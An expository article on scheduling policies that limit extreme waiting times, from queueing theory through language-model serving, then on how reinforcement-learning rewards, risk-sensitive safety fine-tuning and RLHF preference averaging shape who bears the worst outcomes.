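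When many cases together cause a backlog, there is no single long case to go around. Shortest remaining processing time (SRPT) moves short cases forward, so longer ones wait while new short cases keep arriving. Under oldest-first, later arrivals can't delay anyone already waiting. Scully and van Kreveld (2023), in *When Does the Gittins Policy Have Asymptotically Optimal Response Time Tail*, call SRPT "tail-pessimal" for light-tailed workloads, because the chance of a delay falls with its length as slowly as under the worst policy that keeps the server busy.

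Suppose that lengths are exponential with a mean of one hour and the load is 0.9. Under oldest-first, P[T > t] is e^(−0.1t), so the chance falls by a factor of ten every 23 hours. The slowest possible decay rate is (1 − √0.9)², or about 0.0026 per hour, and at that rate the same drop eventually takes about 870 hours.

Few people are that far out in the tail. Under oldest-first, 1 percent of cases in this example take more than 46 hours. In the earlier shortest-first example, a five-hour case, which is among the longest 1 percent, waits an average of 48 hours at this load. Switching to shortest-first would therefore probably improve the 95th percentile and worsen the 99.9th, so a manager who checks only the 95th would miss the harm.

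### No single rule for both

*Is Tail-Optimal Scheduling Possible?* (Wierman and Zwart, 2012) proves that no policy can be tail-optimal for both kinds of workload if it keeps the server busy, has no information about future arrivals and does not learn from past cases. Doing well on both requires knowing the distribution of lengths or learning it.

A scheduler that knows only the load can still perform robustly under both light and heavy tails, as Nair, Wierman and Zwart show in *Tail-robust scheduling using Limited Processor Sharing*. Their design is based on limited processor sharing, in which the server divides its time among a limited number of cases while the rest wait.

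If nobody knows how long individual cases will take, the Gittins policy gives the lowest mean response time. It uses the distribution of case lengths and the time already spent on each case to find the one most likely to finish soon. Scully and van Kreveld prove that it is always strongly tail-optimal for heavy-tailed workloads. For light-tailed workloads, its tail performance can be weakly optimal, as bad as possible, or in between. They also describe a modified version that avoids the worst tail performance and keeps the mean close to the minimum.

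When the two kinds of workload share capacity, a rule that maximizes throughput can pass one group's extreme delays on to the other. Nair, Jagannathan and Wierman (2016), in *When Heavy-Tailed and Light-Tailed Flows Compete*, study a network shared by a bursty, heavy-tailed flow and a steadier, light-tailed one. The classic max-weight rule favors the queue with the largest backlog and achieves the highest possible throughput. But it also gives the light-tailed flow heavy-tailed delays, because a burst in the heavy-tailed flow creates a large backlog, which then gets priority.

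### Small departures from arrival order

For light-tailed workloads, the chance of a long delay under oldest-first is approximately

P[T > t] ≈ Ce^(−γt)

where γ is the decay rate and C is the tail constant. With exponential lengths, γ is simply the capacity slack, as in the formula for guarantees. No policy has a higher decay rate, and for years researchers thought that oldest-first might also have the lowest possible C.

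In 2021 Isaac Grosof and colleagues showed that a policy called Nudge can limit long waits better than serving cases strictly in order of arrival. Nudge sorts cases into short and long and serves them in order of arrival, except that a short case may pass a long one directly ahead of it. Each long case can be passed only once. With cautious settings, Nudge lowers the chance of exceeding any given limit t, not only very large ones.

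Later versions let a short case pass several long ones. Yu and Scully report that the best number to pass is usually more than one but limited, because too much priority for short cases delays the long ones too much. In *On the stochastic and asymptotic improvement of First-Come First-Served and Nudge scheduling*, Van Houdt (2022) plots versions at a load of 0.75, with two equally common types of case, one on average 1.5 times as long as the other. Every version he plots has a better extreme tail than oldest-first, but none is better at every value of t. An agency that has promised 30 days should therefore test a new rule at 30 days rather than judge it by the extreme tail alone.

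Serving people out of arrival order also needs a justification that those in the queue can accept. Charlet and Van Houdt (2024), in *Tail Optimality and Performance Analysis*, note that people often see this as unjust, but that some exceptions to arrival order are common and useful. Nudge is similar to letting someone with a single item go ahead at the supermarket, but it also limits how often the same customer can be passed.

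### How γ-Boost works

Nudge considers only the order of arrival, not the time between arrivals. Yu and Scully's γ-Boost uses both, along with the exact length of each case. It treats a case of length s as if it had arrived earlier than it did, by a boost of

b(s) = (1/γ) log(1/(1 − e^(−γs)))

and serves cases in order of arrival time minus boost. With γ = 0.1 per hour, a one-hour case gets a boost of about 23.5 hours and a ten-hour case gets about 4.6. The short case can therefore overtake the long one only if the long one arrived less than about 19 hours earlier.

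The formula comes from asking which of two waiting cases should go first if the penalty for a response time T is e^(γT). With γ = 0.1, each additional ten hours multiplies the penalty by 2.7. Suppose a ten-hour case arrived at hour 0 and the server becomes free at hour 30.

| One-hour case arrived at | Total cost, long case first | Total cost, short case first |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 15 | 68.1 | 65.3 |
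| Hour 25 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The short case should go first if it arrived at hour 15, but not if it arrived at hour 25. Setting the two penalties equal for any pair of cases gives the boost formula. Yu and Scully also prove that, on one server with a light-tailed workload, this order achieves the lowest possible tail constant.

How far γ-Boost departs from arrival order depends on the load. The next table again assumes exponential lengths with a mean of one hour.

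| Load | γ | Boost, one-hour case | Boost, ten-hour case | Largest head start a short case can overcome | Mean response time, oldest-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 hours | 0.01 hours | 1.9 hours | 2 hours |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 23.5 hours | 4.6 hours | 18.9 hours | 10 hours |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 461 hours | 235 hours | 226 hours | 100 hours |

Yu and Scully report that γ-Boost lowers the tail constant by up to 50 percent when lengths vary moderately, and by more when they vary widely. Percentiles fall by a smaller proportion. At a load of 0.9, a 30 percent lower constant means that 30 percent fewer cases miss a distant deadline, but the 99th percentile falls only from about 46 hours to 42.5. The gain matters most to a service that has a fixed deadline and pays a penalty for each case that misses it.

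### What long cases lose

Offices rarely know a case's exact length in advance, but they usually know its type, which γ-Boost can use instead. If lengths within a type are exponentially distributed with mean m, the boost becomes (1/γ) log(1/(γm)).

In the earlier example of half-hour and two-hour claims with a total load of 0.9, γ is about 0.073, and a short claim can overtake a long one that arrived up to 19 hours before it. The γ-CounterBoost rule replaces the hours with a count of arrivals, which is easier to run by hand. In this example, a short claim goes ahead of any waiting long claim among the previous 20 arrivals. Charlet and Van Houdt, who proposed the rule, prove that it has the lowest tail constant in a broad class of policies that use only the types and the order of arrival. A version for busy systems needs only the arrival rate, the mean length of each type and the mean squared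 length over all cases.

Their formulas also show that the longest waits get worse for long claims. Across all claims, the chance of a response time beyond a very high limit is about 20 percent lower than under oldest-first. The chance of a very long wait falls by 54 percent for short claims but rises by 76 percent for long ones. The extreme percentiles of waiting time fall by about 10.6 hours for short claims and rise by 7.8 hours for long ones.

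A policy can therefore be the best of its kind for the overall tail and still lengthen the longest waits of the group that already waited longest. An office that judges policies by the worst-off group would keep oldest-first here. The penalty for long claims stays at 7.8 hours however far into the tail one looks, whereas under a strict short-first rule it keeps growing.

### Several servers

With several servers, a scheduler also has to keep them all busy. Yu, Harlev and colleagues prove in *A Tale of Two Traffics* (2025) that γ-Boost remains optimal as load approaches 1. But in their simulations with ten servers and exponentially distributed case lengths, it did worse than oldest-first even at a load of 0.95. Favoring short cases can leave a few long ones until the end, when some servers are idle.

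The solution, γ-CombinedBoost, adds a second boost that grows with a case's length. With k servers, this boost equals (k − 1)/k of the time the case needs, so with ten servers a ten-hour case gets nine extra hours of boost. Very short and very long cases both gain priority over those in between. The policy performed best overall in the simulations, but the proof that it is optimal again covers only loads approaching 1.

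Long cases should also get some priority when the workload is heavy-tailed. In *SPLIT*, Zhouzi Li and colleagues prove that SRPT on several servers is only weakly tail-optimal. Their alternative gives one server to the largest case and runs SRPT on the others. With ten servers and a load of 0.85, the spare capacity equals 1.5 servers, so the office can set one aside for the largest case. An enormous case then takes little more than its own processing time, which is the minimum under any policy.

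Above a load of 0.9, the other nine servers could not keep up while the tenth worked on an enormous case. In October 2026, Li, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf solved the problem for these higher loads in *DynaSPLIT*. At a load of 0.95, spare capacity is half a server. Under the power law used earlier, if the scheduler always withheld a tenth of that spare capacity from the largest case, the chance of an extreme delay would be at least 17 percent above the minimum. But withholding nothing would leave no slack for the other cases, and their backlog could build up.

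DynaSPLIT withholds a share of capacity from the largest case, and that share is smaller for larger cases. An enormous case stays so long that surges and lulls in the other work mostly average out, so withholding a small share is enough. The proof assumes that the scheduler knows every case's length, can interrupt cases without overhead and can divide a server's time freely. Few human services meet these conditions, but the result still undermines the common assumption that limiting the longest waits always means putting short cases first.

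### Scheduling requests to language models

Servers that run language models can switch between requests quickly, but an answer's length is unknown until it is finished. In *Beyond Prediction*, Yueying Li and colleagues ran the same prompts 20 times each on two models. For some conversational prompts, the standard deviation of the answer's length was as much as 47 percent of its mean. Even a very good predictor would therefore make large errors.

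Their scheduler, UniBoost, adapts γ-Boost to work without predictions. It replaces the unknown total length with the number of tokens processed so far or the length of the prompt, whichever is greater. A request's boost shrinks as its answer gets longer, but arriving earlier still raises its priority.

UniBoost also adjusts γ as traffic changes, using recent response times:

γ = log(5) / (99th percentile − 95th percentile)

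If the two percentiles are 16 seconds apart, γ is about 0.1 per second. When the slowest requests become much slower than the rest, γ falls and short requests get more priority. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses log(99) − log(95) in place of log(5), which makes γ about 39 times smaller. Anyone who reproduces the method should check which version the software uses, because the difference would greatly change which requests go first.

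Li and colleagues tested UniBoost on models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, using workloads that included recorded conversations, reasoning problems and mixtures of the two. Across workloads, the 99th percentile of completion time was up to 35 to 50 percent lower than under a version of SRPT given every answer's length in advance. The next table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model with 70 percent reasoning requests.

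| Measure | UniBoost compared with SRPT with perfect prediction |
|---|---|
| Completion time, mean | 19% longer |
| Completion time, 95th percentile | 1% shorter |
| Completion time, 99th percentile | 35% shorter |
| Time to first token, mean | 52% shorter |
| Time to first token, 99th percentile | 34% shorter |
| Time between tokens, mean | 25% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1% more |

Users see the answer begin sooner, but on average it finishes later. Completion times improve almost entirely among the slowest few percent of requests. An operator who cares mainly about the mean would choose SRPT if perfect predictions were available, and one who must meet a 99th-percentile guarantee would choose UniBoost.

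### Why memory limits complicate the theory

γ-Boost's guarantee assumes that interrupting a case costs nothing. A language model server stores intermediate results for every token of a request in the memory of its graphics processor. This store, the KV cache, grows as the answer gets longer. If the server pauses a long request, it must either keep the cache, which leaves less room for other requests, or remove it and later reload or recompute it.

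Rules that favor requests with little work done can shorten waits in a mathematical model but lengthen them on a real machine. They keep starting new requests, so more half-finished ones compete for memory. The server then spends more time moving or rebuilding caches, so requests take longer to finish and the memory shortage gets worse.

UniBoost limits this by reconsidering a request's priority only when its answer reaches 256, 512, 1,024 tokens and so on. Between these points, the server does not remove a request it has started serving. A request with a 10,000-token answer can therefore lose its place at most six times. In a test on a single graphics processor with little spare memory, this change cut the longest delays by a further factor of 1.5 to 2.

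Li and colleagues identify other gaps between the theory and their system. The server processes many requests at once, its speed depends on which requests are in the batch, and some coding workloads are heavy-tailed. They extend a proof of a limit on the delay that later arrivals can cause any one request, but the proof covers only a single server that handles one request at a time, so the evidence for the real system is experimental.

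One experiment in the paper tested whether long requests starve. Nine in ten requests were short, with about 100 output tokens, and the rest were long, with 6,000. The table gives times in seconds. Sarathi is a batching method used in common serving software.

| | Sarathi | SRPT with perfect prediction | UniBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests, 99th percentile | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Long requests, mean | 88.5 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
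| Long requests, 99th percentile | 199.7 | 196.5 | 200.5 |
| Slowest long request | 205.5 | 246.3 | 245.9 |
| Time long requests spent paused, 99th percentile | 6.6 | 18.6 | 9.1 |

UniBoost paused long requests for less time than SRPT but did not finish them sooner. No scheduler starved long requests, meaning that later ones were not systematically slower than earlier ones. Completion times for short requests hardly varied under any scheduler, which suggests that queues stayed short despite a nominal load of 0.99. The test is therefore weak evidence about what happens to long requests when a backlog builds up.

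### A short tail does not protect each client

A server often handles requests from many clients, such as companies that build products on the same model. If one client sends 1 percent of all requests and waits ten minutes every time, the 99th percentile wait across all clients may still be short.

The Virtual Token Counter (VTC) tries to treat clients equally by giving the next turn to the client that has used the fewest tokens. Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) show in *Token Latency Fairness* that equal shares over a long period do not prevent long delays for individual requests. They ran a client with modest demand alongside one with very high demand and measured how long the first client waited for the first token of an answer. The wait was 3.2 seconds with their own system, FairInference. It was 28 times as long with VTC, or about a minute and a half, and 66 times as long with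 a standard server with no fairness mechanism.

The heavy client delayed the other client by filling the batches with its own requests and by pushing the other client's caches out of memory. Counting tokens corrects the totals later but doesn't limit either delay when it occurs.

FairInference guarantees that if a client would have received a token after d seconds with its own fair share of the machine, it will receive that token within d + δ seconds on the shared machine, whatever other clients do. The operator chooses δ. The scheduler turns this guarantee into a deadline for each token and reserves some memory for a client when rebuilding its cache would take too long.

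The fair share matters as much as δ. With ten clients, it is a tenth of the machine, so an answer that would take one second on the whole machine might have a deadline of around ten seconds plus δ. The guarantee protects a client from other clients, but not from an operator who puts too many clients on one server. It also covers only clients who stay within their share. An application with a million users counts as one client, so one of its users could still wait behind all the others.

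*FairBatching* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "fairness" differently, to mean dividing computing time fairly between reading new prompts and continuing answers already under way. This cut the longest waits for a first token by a factor of up to 2.29, but it guarantees nothing for any particular client. An auditor should ask who or what a "fair" scheduler treats equally.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equinox*, do compare clients, but they argue that token counts are a poor measure of service. Two clients can use the same number of tokens and experience very different delays. Equinox therefore charges each request to its client as

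client weight × (input tokens + 4 × output tokens) / (1 + 0.1 × total time)

where total time is the wait plus the predicted processing time. A request with 500 input and 500 output tokens counts as 2,500 units if it takes no time and 1,250 if the total time is 10. Clients with slow service build up charges more slowly and so get their next turn sooner. Equinox combines this figure with a second one for the operator's interests, based on throughput and use of the processor, and serves the client with the lowest combined score. In tests, it reduced the time to first token by up to 60 percent compared with VTC.

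### Paid priority and languages that need more tokens

The client weight in Equinox also lets an operator sell priority. Halving a client's weight halves what the scheduler counts against it, so the client can use about twice as much service before losing its turn. A price then replaces the delay weight, and the order of service reflects what clients can pay as well as how much delay hurts them.

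The design of a paid tier determines how much longer everyone else waits. Suppose paid requests use a fifth of a single server's capacity and always go first. By the formula for priority classes, unpaid requests then wait 25 percent longer on average than under oldest-first, and twice as long if paid requests use half the capacity. In a busy system, where waits are already long, these increases add a lot of time.

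The operator could instead give paid requests a fixed boost of ten seconds, so that a paid request could overtake an unpaid one only if it arrived within ten seconds after it. If paid requests use a fifth of capacity, about two seconds of paid work arrives in those ten seconds, so the average unpaid request is delayed by at most about two seconds at any load. This estimate is rough for servers that process requests in batches, but a regulator or customer can still ask how much later a paying client can arrive and still go first.

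Some people may also get slower service because the same message can need more tokens in their language than in another. Wei and colleagues found that producing output tokens takes over 90 percent of the time a request spends on the server. An answer that needs twice as many tokens will therefore take nearly twice as long, even with no queue.

The scheduler can add to this disadvantage. A token counter records twice as much use for the same conversation, and a rule that favors short requests puts the longer version further back. Under γ-Boost, doubling the length reduces the boost by (1/γ) log(1 + e^(−γs)), which is always less than 0.7/γ. With γ = 0.1 per second, the longer version loses less than seven seconds of priority, whereas SRPT sets no such limit. An auditor can measure the combined effect by sending the same questions in several languages at the same times of day and comparing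 the times to the first and last token.

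## Writing the criterion into a learning system's objective

Rules such as γ-Boost follow a formula derived in advance. A learning scheduler finds its rule by trial and error, so its designers influence who waits mainly through how they score its choices. The usual kind of score can express a weighted average, but not most other criteria for distributing waits.

### Reward and expected return

In reinforcement learning, a program observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. It does this many times and gradually changes its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Researchers call the program an agent. For a scheduler, the state might be the number of people in each queue, the action the choice of the next case, and the reward one point per completed case. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

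J = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …]

where r_t is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, which has nothing to do with the γ in γ-Boost, is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count a little less. In the standard setup, each reward depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call this a Markov reward.

Suppose an agent decides each hour which of two queues one employee works on, and both queues always have people waiting. The employee completes three cases an hour in queue A and one in queue B. If the employee spends a share x of the hours on B, throughput is 3 − 2x cases an hour, so an agent that maximizes throughput never serves B.

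Counting each completion in B as w completions cannot make a mixture, such as a quarter of the hours for B, the only best policy for any fixed w. The agent still serves only A if w is below 3, and it serves only B if w is above 3. At exactly 3, every division of the hours scores the same, including one that ignores B.

### What a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that this limit is general. They consider goals that combine several expected returns, J_1 to J_k, such as the completions in each of k queues. They then ask when a single Markov reward would rank all policies in the same order as the combined goal. This is possible only if the goal amounts to maximizing a fixed weighted sum,

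w_1J_1 + w_2J_2 + … + w_kJ_k

The proof represents a policy by counts of how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. Any expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward, so it is a linear function of the counts. Suppose a single reward ranks policies by J_1 to J_k alone. Two policies with the same k returns must then have the same return under that reward. Small changes of policy can shift the counts in every direction the environment allows, so no shift that leaves all k returns unchanged can affect the return under the single reward. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of the k returns. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to Harsanyi's result about social welfare.

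The theorem rules out maximizing one return subject to a minimum on another, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the minimum. It also rules out maximizing the lowest return, unless the same return is the lowest under every policy. In the two-queue example, if B must get a quarter of the hours, policies improve as x rises to a quarter and get worse after that, a pattern no linear function of x can match.

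Markov rewards are similarly limited in expressing attitudes to risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the outcome. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank every sequence of events in the same order, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The proof requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, and almost everyone uses a higher one. No Markov reward can therefore have a return equal to the logarithm of another's.

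Both results require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If a designer only wants one policy to come out best, and that policy takes a definite action in each state, a suitable Markov reward always exists. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because agents in complicated environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect ones correctly. Their requirement seems right for schedulers, since any scheduler an office runs will be imperfect.

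*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that even a short list of acceptable policies can be impossible to express with a Markov reward. One of its counterexamples can be adapted to the two queues. Suppose an office may serve queue A in the morning and B in the afternoon, or the reverse, but not the same queue all day. The two acceptable days together serve each queue once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and so do the two unacceptable days. If the reward depends only on the queue and the time of day, both pairs have the same total, so the unacceptable days can't both score lower than the acceptable ones. The paper also provides algorithms that, for a fully described environment, find a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

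### Whether a constraint is a coherent goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) reach compatible results in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* but draw a different lesson from them. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximizing the expected sum of a single reward can represent any goal. Bowling and colleagues prove that it holds exactly when a person's preferences satisfy five axioms.

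Four of the axioms are standard in decision theory. Preferences must cover every pair of options and must not be circular. Independence requires that someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. Continuity requires that if one option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle one. The new axiom, about time, requires that when the same event comes before two possible futures, it only multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, which acts as the discount.

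Preferences under a constraint can violate the independence and continuity axioms. Suppose an office wants to complete as many cases as possible while giving B at least a quarter of its hours on average. It prefers plan G, which gives B exactly a quarter, to plan H, which gives B none. Now suppose the office must choose between two gambles, each a coin flip between one of these plans and serving only B. The gamble with G gives B 62.5 percent of the hours on average and completes 1.75 cases an hour. The gamble with H gives B 50 percent and completes 2 cases an hour. Both meet the minimum, so the office now prefers the gamble with H, which violates independence because it preferred G to H before the same alternative was added to each.

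Someone who accepts the axioms can conclude that the office should drop its constraint and decide how much a completion in B is worth. The office can reply that it promised the people in B a minimum and never agreed to trade it away. That reply has some force, but the example also shows a weakness in constraints on averages. The office could satisfy the rule by tossing a coin to decide whether to ignore B or serve only B, and B would get nothing half the time. An office that objects to that needs a rule for each day or week, which a single reward can express if the agent observes enough.

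### Learning the multiplier

With a minimum of a quarter, the best policy gives B exactly a quarter of the hours and completes 2.5 cases an hour. To find it, designers commonly add a bonus λ, the multiplier, for each hour that B gets, and maximize

3 − 2x + λ(x − 1/4)

An hour on A is now worth 3 and an hour on B is worth 1 + λ, so they are equal when λ is 2. This is the number of completions the office loses for each further hour it reserves for B.

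Fixing λ at 2 only brings back the tie. The agent has to keep adjusting the multiplier, raising it while B gets too little and lowering it while B gets more than the minimum. Suppose ties go to A, and λ starts at zero, rises by 0.1 after each hour on A and falls by 0.3 after each hour on B. The agent serves A for 21 hours, until λ reaches 2.1, and then serves B for an hour, which lowers λ to 1.8. From then on it repeats three hours on A and one on B.

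In the example, people in B get nothing for the first 21 hours, so an office should start with a reasonable guess for the multiplier λ or train the agent in a simulation. If a developer freezes λ at 2.1 and lets the agent find the best policy for that value, the agent will serve only B. To avoid this, the system has to keep adjusting λ while it runs, or the developer has to average the policies from many stages of training.

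An agent that serves B with probability 0.25 each hour also meets the constraint on average, but B then has a 10 percent chance of getting no service during an eight-hour day. The repeating pattern gives B two hours every day. If the constraints require more capacity than is available, the multipliers keep growing, which is a warning that no policy can satisfy them.

Skalse and Abate suggest a related method for goals without a fixed minimum, such as maximizing the product of the completions in the two queues. The agent uses a weighted sum and recalculates the weights at each stage from the current totals. If B gets a quarter of the hours, A averages 2.25 completions an hour and B averages 0.25. Another hour on A would add 133 percent of A's current hourly average, and another hour on B would add 400 percent of B's, so the agent shifts time to B. The percentages become equal when each queue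 gets half the hours. The method works for any smooth function of the expected returns. Like the constraint, it makes averages fair but doesn't guarantee anything about a particular day.

### What the agent has to observe

Suppose the harm of a wait grows with the square of its length. An office can write this as an hourly reward by subtracting 2t + 1 points for each person who has already waited t whole hours. A three-hour wait then reduces the total reward by 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 points, which is three squared. The agent has to observe how long each person has waited. If it observes only the number of people in the queue, it cannot distinguish five people who arrived ten minutes ago from five who have waited since yesterday.

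Bowling and colleagues use a simple example to show why a risk-averse agent needs memory. An agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer penalizes variation in the total heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of the first reward so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if it remembers the first reward. This goal violates the axiom about time, and they fix the problem by adding the missing information to the state.

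This is consistent with the theorem about curved functions, which compares rewards defined on the same states. Skalse and Abate mention that such functions become possible when the agent never returns to an earlier state, but object that designing the reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment. That objection is weaker for queues, where the missing information is often just a timestamp.

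Giving the agent memory also breaks the tie between the two queues. Suppose the agent tracks how many hours B has had today, and at the end of an eight-hour day it loses 3 points for each hour B received short of two. Ignoring B all day scores 24 − 6 = 18 points, one hour on B scores 22 − 3 = 19, two hours score 20 and three hours score 18. The required mixture is now the only best policy, even though the agent maximizes a single reward. To get this result, the office had to replace a minimum for the average day with a minimum for every day, which is probably closer to what people in B would want.

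A percentile target needs elapsed waits too. The reward can subtract a fixed penalty when a case passes its deadline, scaled by a multiplier that rises until few enough cases are late. After the deadline, that penalty gives the agent no further reason to serve the case, so the office also has to add a penalty for each extra hour.

### Optimizing a worst-share average

The average wait of the slowest tenth is awkward to optimize, because nobody knows which cases will belong to that tenth until the others are finished. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a standard formula that gets around this. They apply it to rewards, where the worst outcomes are the lowest. For a wait W and a worst share α, the same formula is

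worst-share average = lowest value over η of [η + (1/α) × E[(W − η)_+]]

where η is a threshold and (W − η)_+ is the time a person waits beyond it, or zero for anyone who waits less. Take the earlier policy R, under which 80 people wait 6 minutes and 20 people wait 20, and let α be 0.1. A threshold of 10 minutes gives 10 + 10 × 0.2 × 10 = 30, and a threshold of 25 gives 25. The lowest value is 20, at a threshold of 20, and 20 minutes is indeed the average wait of the slowest tenth.

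The agent learns the threshold η and the policy together. It raises η when more than a tenth of waits exceed it and lowers η when fewer do. The threshold has to move because a better policy changes which waits count as the longest. The agent loses 1/α, or ten, points for every minute anyone waits beyond the threshold. For a fixed threshold, this penalty is an ordinary step-by-step reward, provided the agent observes elapsed waits.

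This method needs a lot of data because the agent can learn about waits beyond the threshold from only about one case in ten when α is 0.1, and from only one in a hundred when α is 0.01.

### Rare harmful answers from language models

Developers of language models face the same choice of objective, but they average over a model's answers, or over the people who judge those answers, rather than over waits. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices and score each answer. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting version.

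A variant called Safe RLHF learns a separate score for harm, called the cost, and maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. A model can meet this limit and still produce a few very harmful answers if the rest are harmless enough. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its method, RAD, compares each percentile of the cost with the same percentile for the starting model, adds up the reductions and requires the total to reach a set minimum. A multiplier enforces the requirement, as in the two-queue example. Developers can also weight the percentiles. Equal weights target the average cost, and weights on the top percentiles target the worst-share average.

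The method counts only reductions. It would count a switch from the earlier policy P (10 minutes for everyone) to Q (4 minutes for 90 people and 50 for ten) as an average reduction of 5.4 minutes, leaving out the longer waits of the ten. If all the weight were on the slowest tenth, it would record no reduction and reject the switch. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not by itself prove that costs fell at every percentile, but they report that increases typically shrink towards zero during training.

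They tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and repeated each run three times. The table shows four of the seven weightings they tried. The middle column gives the reduction in average cost from the starting model, with Safe RLHF's reduction set to 100. The last column compares answers to prompts from HarmBench, a separate set designed to elicit harmful answers, as judged by another language model.

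| Training method | Answers rated safe | Reduction in average cost | Less harmful than Safe RLHF / more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 0 | |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | 100 | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 106 | 38% / 40% |
| RAD, worst-share weights | 97% | 92 | 29% / 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 107 | 28% / 20% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 98 | 30% / 21% |

Compared with Safe RLHF, worst-share weights made more answers safe, but the average cost was higher and the model lost more often on helpfulness. The exponential and power weights, which emphasize the higher percentiles without ignoring the rest, seem a better compromise because helpfulness stayed about level. The other differences in average cost are small compared with the variation between runs.

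Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD consistently produced more safe answers than Safe RLHF. Their figures don't quite support this, because equal weights gave 92 percent and a weighting that targeted a single percentile gave 88. The cost model that guided training also rated the answers as safe or unsafe, so the HarmBench comparison is a more independent test, and RAD's advantage on it is modest.

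Liu and colleagues train a model that takes α as an input, so an operator can adjust its caution after training. In one experiment, they used a very small model, with 70 million parameters, and scored how harmless its answers were. The worst fifth of answers averaged 5.57 for a model trained on the worst 90 percent and 8.48 for one trained on the worst 10 percent. The adjustable model averaged 8.54, close to the 8.58 of a model trained specifically for the worst fifth. Caution did not reduce the broader average on this task. It apparently did on a task of writing positive film reviews, though results varied widely between runs.

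The two methods define the tail differently. RAD pools the answers to all prompts, while Liu and colleagues take the worst share of answers to each prompt and then average over prompts. If a model always answers questions about one rare topic badly, those answers fall in the pooled tail, but the per-prompt average barely changes. A scheduler's designer can likewise measure the slowest tenth of all cases or the slowest tenth within each type.

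### Averages over people

RLHF usually pools comparisons from everyone, so people who want different things all contribute to one score. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) criticize this in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They simulated 60 raters, 20 each preferring concise, detailed and technical answers. A single reward model predicted 46.9 percent of choices correctly, and its accuracy differed by 15.9 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups. When they sorted raters into three clusters and trained a separate reward model for each, accuracy rose to 67.9 percent and the gap fell to 9.6 points.

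The experiment illustrates the problem but is weak evidence about how serious it is. The single model was right less than 50 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the gap to a majority dominating minorities, yet they assigned the same number of raters to each group. They describe the work as a diagnosis in a controlled setting and did not train a language model with the results.

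A more general difficulty is that a comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose 60 percent of users rate answer X at 0.6 and answer Y at 0.5, while the other 40 percent rate X at 0 and Y at 1. Y averages 0.70 and X only 0.36, but X wins 60 percent of comparisons if people always choose the answer they rate higher. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of average satisfaction under the best possible policy to average satisfaction under the learned one. In this example, the ratio would be 1.9 for a learned policy that always gave X.

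Inconsistent choices help, because people with weak preferences choose almost at random and their votes nearly cancel out. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, a parameter β describes how reliably people pick the answer they like better. With β at 2, X would win only 38 percent of comparisons in this example and Y would rightly come out ahead. As β grows, the strength of people's preferences becomes harder to recover. Gölz and colleagues proved that the best achievable distortion is

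(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

which is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 5 when β is 10. They showed that a different method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves it. That method looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in comparisons across the population. For RLHF, they found that distortion can grow exponentially with β.

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defended RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. They trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers the model gives before RLHF. If the two have the same distribution and the developer caps extreme reward scores, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which matches the best achievable rate up to a constant factor. A mismatch adds a further factor that depends on its size. A developer who reuses comparisons of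 an older model's answers might therefore get more distortion than one who collects new comparisons.

This result rebuts the claim that RLHF must fail on average when people disagree. But a utilitarian average can still be high when one group does badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measure each group's satisfaction against what it would get from the best fixed mix of answers for that group. Their method, GLHF, keeps a separate mix for each group and combines the mixes for people who belong to several groups. It gives more influence to any group whose own mix does better in comparisons than the answers its members are getting.

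They tested the idea on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. One of the six overlapping groups contained everyone, and the others were defined by traits such as age, expertise and having children. Each person in the training set contributed one simulated comparison, and the researchers used the ratings of people held out of training to measure satisfaction. The table gives the distortion for the worst-off group, where 1 means the group did as well as it would have under its own best mix.

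| Policy | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 |
| All four coffees equally often | 1.12 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

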